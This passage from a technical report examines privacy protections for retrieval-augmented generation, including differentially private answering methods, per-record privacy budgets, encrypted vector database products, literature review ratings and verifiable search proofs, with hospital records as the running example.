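| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Natural Questions, OPT-1.3B | 37 | 29 | 43 | 53 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 72 | 80 | 87 |

Voting only when needed did better throughout, but it beat the same model without documents mostly at ε = 10 or above. With larger privacy budgets, its accuracy came close to that of the same vote without noise.

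These tests were easier than a hospital's questions would be. Koga and colleagues removed every question with fewer than 20 relevant passages because they expected private methods to fail on them. They also acknowledge that recent models have usually seen Wikipedia in training, which may be why Llama scored 94% on TriviaQA at ε = 5. On a third set, made of real medical dialogues, the best scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 at every privacy budget from ε = 5 to 40, so we can learn little from that test about whether the answers used the records.

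The method also needs a lot of computing. With 50 voters, every word takes 51 runs of the model instead of one.

### How common does a fact have to be?

Grislain tested DP-RAG on about 5,000 synthetic medical records describing invented diseases and treatments, which no model could have learned about in training. Like Koga and colleagues' system, DP-RAG gives each copy of the model one record, but it combines the copies' probabilities for every possible next word instead of counting one vote per copy. It caps each record's influence, adds the probabilities from a copy with no private records, and draws the next word at random, with better-supported words more likely.

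At an ε of about 5, accuracy became reasonable only when at least 100 records, or 2% of the collection, held the same piece of information. This experiment is probably a better guide to private data than the Wikipedia tests, although it is a single experiment with made-up records. Its δ of 0.001 is also too high for a collection of 5,000 records. A system that published each record with that probability would reveal five per answer on average and still meet the δ part of the guarantee.

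### Publishing keywords instead of sentences

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Flemings and colleagues, 2026) describes DP-KSA, a system that avoids holding a vote for every word. The model writes 80 complete answers, each from a different record, and software counts how many answers contain each word.

One test question asks who lives in the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. Suppose (with invented counts) that "imperial" appears in 61 answers, "family" in 58 and the next most common word in 17. Changing one record can lower one count by one and raise another by one, so it can narrow the gap of 41 between the second and third words by at most two. The top two words therefore stay the same whichever record changes, and the system can publish them exactly. The system adds noise both when choosing where to cut the list and when testing that the gap exceeds two, because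 those decisions depend on the records.

The model then writes the final answer from the question and the keywords alone. Anything computed only from a private output uses no more of the privacy budget, a rule called post-processing, so the answer can be any length. If the gap fails the test, the model gets no keywords and has to rely on its training to answer the question.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from each of the same two public sets, with δ = 0.0001. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the word-overlap score on Natural Questions rose from 21.67 without documents to 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. On TriviaQA, it rose from 55.12 to 56.92 at ε = 5. At ε = 1, the keywords did not clearly help on Natural Questions.

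The gains at low ε are small enough to be chance, since one question out of 100 can move the average by a full point. Unprotected retrieval, which gave the model the two best passages, generally did better on Natural Questions than even noise-free keywords. But on TriviaQA, one small model did better with private keywords at ε = 5 than with the unprotected passages on three of four measures, perhaps because agreement among 80 passages is a better signal than two passages that could be wrong.

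### A separate budget for every record

Each guarantee so far covers one answer. A hundred answers at ε = 10 add up to a total ε of 1,000. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeating Koga and colleagues' method needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to match the accuracy of the paper's own systems at a total of 10.

Those systems, MURAG and MURAG-ADA, give every record its own budget. A question about warfarin then doesn't use up the budget of a maternity note. Suppose every record starts with a budget of 10 and each question costs 5. MURAG charges 5 to every record whose relevance score passes a fixed threshold, and it retires any record that can't afford another question. No record ever contributes to more than two answers, so the total stays at ε = 10 however many questions arrive. In general, if a record may serve $M$ questions at $\varepsilon_q$ each, then

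$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \le M\,\varepsilon_q$$

This accounting needs a threshold because, if the system deducted privacy budget only from the top $k$ records, the deduction for one record would depend on which others were in the collection. But a fixed threshold can waste budget. It may admit 300 records for one question when the system needs only 50, and all 300 then lose some of their budget.

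MURAG-ADA sets a new threshold for each question. It groups records into narrow bands by score, then works down from the top band, adding up noisy counts until the total is about the number of records it needs. Only records in the bands it counts use any of their privacy budget. In the tests, finding the threshold used ε = 1 of each question's budget.

Wu and colleagues set $M = 1$ in their main tests, so each record could help answer only one question. At a total ε of 10, both systems beat a model without documents in most cases, on 100 questions from each of the two public sets. Results were similar on MQuAKE, which has 400 questions in linked groups about the same people and things.

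The next table shows what percentage of the records that the systems retrieved truly belonged among the 50 most relevant.

| Threshold | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (MURAG) | 78.8 | 72.2 | 17.6 |
| Private, for each question (MURAG-ADA) | 92.6 | 94.6 | 40.7 |
| Exact, for each question (not private) | 99.4 | 99.6 | 43.5 |

On MQuAKE, even an exact threshold reached only 43.5%, so most of the loss must come from retirement, because earlier questions had used up the records that later ones needed. MURAG-ADA gave much better answers than MURAG on these linked questions, but MURAG did better on unrelated ones, where a private threshold didn't justify the extra privacy budget it used. Letting each record serve five questions improved the answers but multiplied the total ε by five.

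### What attacks show at ε = 10

Both groups also tested membership inference attacks and measured their success by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random document in the collection above a random one outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Zhang reports AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66 without protection and 0.45 to 0.53 at ε = 10.

The guarantee is much weaker than the low scores suggest. At ε = 10, it allows an attack to reach an AUC of up to 0.99995, compared with 0.73 at ε = 1. The scores show that these attacks failed on these collections, but a better attack might succeed. Zhang adds that the present and absent documents came from different sources, so an attack might partly be telling the two sources apart.

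Wu and colleagues used the attack of Naseh and colleagues, in which the attacker asks 30 questions about each target. With $M = 1$, a record can help answer only one of those questions before it is retired. That limit alone could defeat the attack, so the result doesn't show how well the noise would protect a record that stayed in use.

The main tests of three of the five systems that Zhang compares use ε values near 10. Zhang found no justification for this value based on how the systems would be deployed, and concludes that it reflects the level at which the methods become useful.

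### Other ways to spend less

Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) object in *Only Pay What You Must Spend* that checking whether the records matter also uses privacy budget. Their system, SparsePay-RAG, uses the public model's confidence instead. It tracks a word's probability through the network's layers and consults the records only if that probability ends up low or unstable. It also sorts the records into public topics, limits how often questions may use each topic, and protects only the difference the records make to the model's predictions. When a question's budget runs out, the public model finishes the answer.

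Sun and colleagues report a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than earlier methods. But if a model is highly confident in a wrong answer, SparsePay-RAG may never consult the records that contradict it, such as those of a hospital. Koga and colleagues' method uses part of its privacy budget on a check that would usually detect the disagreement.

The owner can also use the whole privacy budget before anyone asks a question. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) presents DP-SynRAG, which groups records by common keywords chosen using noisy counts. A language model then rephrases all the records in a group at once, and the system combines its word scores for each record to write one synthetic text. Users search only the synthetic texts, so by the post-processing rule they can ask as many questions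 as they like without using more of the budget.

On three datasets, DP-SynRAG beat earlier private methods in most cases. Unlike the synthetic records of Zeng and colleagues, its synthetic texts have a formal privacy guarantee, and each draws on many records instead of imitating one. But the system can't use any detail the synthetic texts leave out to answer later questions, and Sun and colleagues note that updating the collection requires regenerating the texts, which takes substantial resources.

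Because the systems apply ε to different things, the same number can mean very different levels of protection:

| System | ε in main tests | What ε covers | Total after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | About 10 | One answer | About 1,000 |
| DP-RAG | About 5 | One answer | About 500 |
| DP-KSA | 1 to 8 | One answer | 100 to 800 |
| MURAG and MURAG-ADA | 10 | All answers | 10 |
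| DP-SynRAG | 10 | The synthetic collection | 10 |

*DP2-RAG*, by Cai, He and colleagues, protects both retrieval and generation. It adds noise to the search over passages and corrects the bias this causes in the ranking. The language model then reads private substitutes for the passages. Each stage has a proven privacy guarantee, as do the two together. On six benchmarks, the system leaked over 15% less than strong alternatives, and its search was nearly as accurate as one without protection.

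A 15% reduction is still far from revealing almost nothing. The guarantee for the substitutes also applies to single tokens rather than whole passages. If each token is protected with a given ε, the ε for a 200-token passage could be 200 times as large, weakening the guarantee.

### Why one patient's facts disappear

Suppose a researcher asks on which day last year Mrs Alvarez bled. Without her note, a system that guessed would be right about 0.27% of the time (1 in 365). At ε = 1, ignoring δ, having the note can raise that to at most 0.74%. The guarantee therefore rules out a reliable answer, which would require the system to behave very differently with the note than without it.

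At ε = 10 the guarantee no longer rules out a correct answer, but the voting usually does. Her note controls only one of the 30 votes, and the other 29 are based on text about other people, so more voters or better models won't fix this. Grislain acknowledges that DP-RAG will censor knowledge that is too specific to one individual.

Differentially private answers therefore suit questions about patterns, such as what usually causes bleeding in patients on warfarin. Mrs Alvarez's doctor needs a system that checks permissions and then shows the actual note. Questions about rare diseases fall in between. If five hospitals have three patients each, their 15 records can supply at most 15 of the 30 votes, and DP-RAG needed 100 records.

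Voting also cannot answer some questions about patterns. If each copy reads a single note, no copy can determine how many patients on a ward have HIV, even though a noisy count would answer that easily.

### When one person has many records

Most of these guarantees protect one record, but a hospital needs to protect all of a patient's records. Koga and colleagues assume that every document comes from a different person. If a patient has $m$ records, the general rule multiplies ε by $m$, so the guarantee for a patient with 20 notes weakens from ε = 10 to ε = 200. The δ term grows even faster. Zhang calculates that with δ = 0.0001 and ε = 10, two records raise δ to about 2.2, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1.

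A question that mentions Mrs Alvarez might retrieve 20 of her notes and ten from other patients. Her notes would then account for 20 of the 30 votes, and the system would probably reveal her diagnosis.

The hospital could merge each patient's notes into a single record, as Grislain suggests, or calculate the noise for whole patients from the start. Either way, it needs a reliable list of which notes belong to which patient. Merging also means the search system has to score and retrieve a patient's entire history as one document.

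### When the budget runs out

If ε covers each answer separately, the owner can either limit the total ε and stop the service when it reaches that limit, or keep answering with a guarantee that weakens with each answer. The limit has to cover all users together, since they can compare answers. If 500 researchers each had a budget of ε = 10, together they could reach a total of 5,000.

MURAG keeps running but gradually loses its most useful records. Zhang calculates that if each record can be used for only one question, a record relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of being gone after about 70 questions. For a record relevant to a quarter of questions, that point comes in fewer than three. Average accuracy can obscure this decline, so Zhang recommends plotting answer quality against the order in which the questions were asked. Related questions about the same records use up the collection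 fastest, and they are closer to how a clinic would use such a system.

In the worst case, someone asks the same question repeatedly, and only the first answer benefits from the records. Wu and colleagues suggest saving the published answers and giving them to the model as documents for later questions, which uses no more of the privacy budget under the post-processing rule. Restoring the records' budgets would greatly weaken the privacy guarantee. A hospital that reset them to 10 every month would reach a total ε of 120 in a year.

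## Which protections are in use, and how can their claims be checked?

Most of the systems described so far are research prototypes. In 2026, most vector database products available to a hospital encrypt its data on disk and on the network, but decrypt it to search.

### What the large vector databases offer

Pinecone's *Security overview* describes a typical hosted service. It lists AES-256 encryption for stored data, TLS for data in transit, private network connections, and roles that limit what each user or program may do. It does not list search over encrypted vectors.

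Pinecone assigns roles for a whole project or organisation, so a hospital that wants separate permissions for each note has to enforce them in its own software. The audit log comes only with the Enterprise plan, and its listed events include logins, new keys and deleted indexes but not searches. An employee who copied the collection by running thousands of searches might leave no trace there, so the hospital would need its own record of who searched for what.

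Some services now let customers manage their own encryption keys. Garg and Kanagala (2024) announced this for Pinecone in *Strengthening security and increasing control with CMEK and API key roles*. TechIntelPro's *Zilliz Cloud Launches Customer-Managed Encryption Keys for Data Sovereignty* (2026) reports that Zilliz, the company behind the open-source database Milvus, followed in March 2026. Zilliz already encrypted stored data by default.

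In both services, the customer manages the key through Amazon's key management service and can withdraw it, for example after a breach. But the database searches decrypted vectors, so it must use the key while it is running. The press release's claim of "true data sovereignty" is exaggerated, because the provider's servers can still read the data during normal operation.

### Can a hospital buy encrypted search?

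Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that query-level encryption of embeddings is "not yet realized in deployed systems". They point out that Weaviate recommends encrypting the disk but keeps vectors readable in memory, and that Milvus exposes readable vectors through its normal interface. In an undated article, IBM Developer also found no native support for encrypting embeddings in vector stores.

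At least two companies sell vector encryption, as an add-on or a separate product. IronCore Labs launched Cloaked AI in November 2023, according to BigDATAwire's *Introducing Cloaked AI* (2023). It encrypts vectors before they reach an ordinary database, using the distance-preserving scheme DCPE. Cyborg's CyborgDB encrypts the vectors, document IDs, text, metadata and search index.

| Product | What it encrypts | Who can read the vectors during a search |
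|---|---|---|
| Pinecone, Zilliz Cloud, Milvus, Weaviate | Stored data, and in some cases traffic | The server |
| Cloaked AI | Each vector, before upload | Only the customer, but the server sees approximate distances |
| CyborgDB | Vectors, IDs, text, metadata and index | The server briefly, or only the client, depending on the set-up |

The statement by Li, Zhou and colleagues is therefore about right for the built-in features of the large databases, but too broad for the whole market. The existence of encrypted products doesn't establish how many customers use them. IronCore Labs' *Cloaked AI* page lists Broadcom, HubSpot and Zendesk as companies that trust IronCore, but this doesn't show that they use Cloaked AI.

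IronCore Labs also gives each group of records, such as one customer's data, its own secret settings, and shuffles the numbers within each vector. The shuffle is the same for every vector in a group, so the distances between them don't change and the host can still look for clusters. For searchable metadata, the company recommends deterministic encryption, which always turns the same value into the same ciphertext. If a hospital encrypted each note's ward name this way, the host could count the notes from each ward and perhaps guess which ward was which.

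### What the reviews measured

Bodea and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and rated each type of protection from 0 to 1 on "relevance" and "maturity". Relevance measures how much attention researchers have paid to the protection. A paper adds 2 points if it implements the protection or gives it a section, 1 if it discusses it, and 0.5 if it only mentions it. Maturity averages the share of papers that published code, the share that tested on more than one dataset, and the share that discussed the cost of deployment.

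Five papers, for example, proposed differential privacy for the source documents. Three implemented it and two only mentioned it, which gives $2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 7$ points, or 0.50 after scaling. One of the five published code, three used several datasets and none discussed costs, so the maturity rating is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.6 + 0}{3} \approx 0.27$$

The table gives the main ratings for protections against leakage.

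| Protection | Relevance | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymising the source documents | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Access control | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Running the language model locally | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Differential privacy for the source documents | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Adding harmless or duplicate records | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Changing how many passages to fetch, or reranking them | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Encryption | 0.19 | 0.22 |
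| Similarity thresholds | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Summarising the text | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Splitting storage between sites | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic data in the vector database | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Differential privacy in reranking | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Neither rating measures whether a protection works. A useless method could score 1 for maturity if it had published code, tests on two datasets and a report of the resources it needs to run. The highest maturity rating in the table, 0.67 for synthetic data, comes from a single paper. Banks and hospitals have used access control for decades, but it scores only 0.17 because few of these papers tested it.

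The ratings also leave out most of the encrypted search systems described earlier, including MESS and Onyx, because Bodea and colleagues ran their last search in July 2025 and excluded preprints less than a year old.

Attacks were the main subject of 56% of the papers in the review, and protections were the main subject of 36%. Only about 40% of the papers published code, and 24% discussed practical costs. The review found very few tests on live systems and none that applied several protections in sequence, as a careful hospital would. Mu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a wider review of security, with 28.4% of the literature on planting false documents and 10.4% on preserving privacy.

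Yaluhin instead rates how likely organisations are to adopt each method, based on its performance, its usefulness and how well it fits the threat. The review covers five families: computing on encrypted or secret-shared data, trusted execution environments (TEEs), fixed scrambling, differential privacy, and combinations of TEEs with scrambling. No family meets more than two of the three criteria, and which one it fails to meet depends on what its security relies on.

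In earlier results, homomorphic encryption hides a prompt but is very slow, while trusted execution environments (TEEs) are fast but vulnerable to physical attacks. Yaluhin also warns of drawbacks that are easy to miss, such as extra work for the client and the need for special software to run the model.

### How to read a privacy claim

A buyer needs to know which party a product protects against. Cyborg promises that "nothing is stored or processed in plaintext without authorization", but the client's search request can supply that authorisation by sending keys for the relevant clusters to the server. The server can then decrypt the embeddings in those clusters to compare distances. It doesn't keep readable copies, so this protects the hospital from someone who steals the disk. A dishonest host could still copy the vectors during a search and try to reconstruct the text. A hospital that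 distrusts its host should choose Cyborg's alternative, which decrypts on the client.

A security proof also lists what the adversary is allowed to learn, often called the leakage. The proof shows that the host's view contains nothing useful beyond that list. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the leakage from $M$ searches might be

$$\mathcal{L} = (I_1, I_2, \dots, I_M)$$

where $I_i$ is the set of record identifiers that search $i$ returns. A scheme with this leakage can have a perfectly sound proof and still let the host infer the topics of records, as the earlier attack on access patterns did.

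This leakage is easy to overlook because search software routinely returns identifiers. Zhang and colleagues give examples from Milvus, Qdrant and Weaviate. Meaningless identifiers don't prevent the attack if they stay the same, but public identifiers make it easier. If an encrypted library identified research papers by their public catalogue numbers, the host could look up each paper's subject.

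Tests of a defence can be misleading because the results depend on the attack used. Several of the defences against embedding inversion were tested against an attack that was trained on unprotected vectors and designed without knowledge of the defence. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested a filter against planted vectors and found that its effect depended on how the attacker had planned the attack. The filter cut the planted share of the top ten results from 77% to 7% when the attacker had used the database's own vectors, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker had used public questions.

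Public test documents cause a different problem, because the language model may have been trained on them and could then answer some questions without retrieval. Of the 72 papers that Bodea and colleagues reviewed, 21 used Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without documents, 65% with ordinary retrieval and 63% with private retrieval. The private system keeps 97% of the accuracy of ordinary retrieval, but only three of the five percentage points that retrieval added, or 60% of the benefit. Readers can't calculate the benefit kept unless the paper also reports accuracy without documents.

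#### What does the ε measure?

The ε in a differential privacy claim means little unless the claim also states what is protected (a token, a note or a patient's whole record) and whether the guarantee covers one answer or all of them.

Some systems protect questions with metric differential privacy, whose $\kappa$ is a different kind of number because its limit of $e^{\kappa d}$ depends on the distance $d$ between two questions' embeddings. At $\kappa = 10$, the limit is about 2.7 for two questions 0.1 apart, but about 485 million for two that are 2 apart, the greatest possible distance between vectors of length 1.

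The value of $\kappa$ also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a designer multiplied every embedding and all the noise by ten, $\kappa$ would fall from 10 to 1 but the protection would be exactly the same. Standard ε does not depend on scale, because it is defined by comparing collections that differ by one record. It is therefore meaningless to ask whether $\kappa = 10$ is safer than ε = 10, and papers that write ε for both make it easy to compare them by mistake.

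Even two ε values for metric differential privacy may need converting to the same distance before they can be compared. Hua and colleagues ran their own system at ε = 64 and RemoteRAG at ε = 15,360. Their 64 applies to a distance of 0.125, which is equivalent to 512 for a distance of 1, so the gap is about 30-fold, compared with 240-fold before conversion.

#### What did the clock include?

Cyborg advertises more than 10,000 searches a second at 95% recall. In Cyborg's own benchmark from May 2026, the same product ran 220 searches a second. Both figures may be correct, since the benchmark used a single thread and required 99% recall.

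In that benchmark, on a million vectors of 768 numbers, encrypted CyborgDB was slightly faster than Weaviate (214 searches a second) and much faster than Qdrant (47). CyborgDB also built its index in two and a half minutes, while the databases using HNSW took 20 to 65. Encryption can't make a search faster, so the advantage must come from something else, such as the different type of index. To measure how much encryption slows CyborgDB, a buyer would have to run it with and without encryption, and check whether the server or the client did the decrypting.

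Research timings can also leave out steps such as preparation or fetching the text. Timings that include the language model can make a slowdown look small. With a shortlist of 500, Hua and colleagues' protection lengthened a complete answer by only about 2%, because generating the text took nearly all of the time. For someone who only wants a list of passages, search times are the more useful comparison.

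*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) pairs every gain reported for encrypted language models with the test conditions and marks missing details as unknown. If a gain has several possible causes, such as a new protocol and another change made at the same time, the paper does not attribute the gain to the protocol.

### Proving that the host ran the search as promised

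Even a host that learns nothing can return bad results. It might search less thoroughly to save money, answer from an old copy of the collection, or rank articles that embarrass a sponsor lower. The customer sees only the final list, so can't easily tell. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector database that can prove it followed the agreed procedure.

1. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the collection and its index. To make the main part, software hashes the records, then hashes those hashes together in a tree until one remains. Changing any record changes the fingerprint.
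2. The customer sends the question's embedding and receives the top results as usual.
3. If the customer disputes the results, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the published procedure, run on the collection with that fingerprint, gives exactly those results, without revealing the stored vectors or the index.

The proof has to express the search as a fixed series of additions and multiplications. V3DB therefore groups the vectors into clusters, pads the clusters to a fixed size, and compares compressed vectors in only a few clusters. Sorting the scores inside the proof would still take a lot of computation, so V3DB checks the sorted result instead.

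The four warfarin passages from the start, with scores of 0.96, 0.94, 0.80 and 0, show roughly how this can work. The provider splits the scores into two groups, the claimed top two (0.96 and 0.94) and the rest (0.80 and 0). The proof checks that together the groups contain exactly the original four scores, and that the lowest score in the first group (0.94) is at least as high as the highest in the second (0.80). This avoids having to sort the scores inside the proof.

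These shortcuts let V3DB produce proofs up to 22 times faster and with up to 40% less memory than a version without them. Checking a proof takes milliseconds, but producing one still takes far more work than the search itself, so the provider does it only when someone complains. A TEE can also show which program ran, but every search has to run inside it in case someone later questions the result, and the customer has to trust the chip maker.

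V3DB hides the collection from the customer but not the question from the provider, who receives its embedding. The proof covers only the search. An approximate search can follow the published procedure and still miss the best passage, and the language model can misstate the passages' content. A publisher that left out an embarrassing article before publishing the fingerprint would pass every audit, but removing an article later would change the fingerprint.
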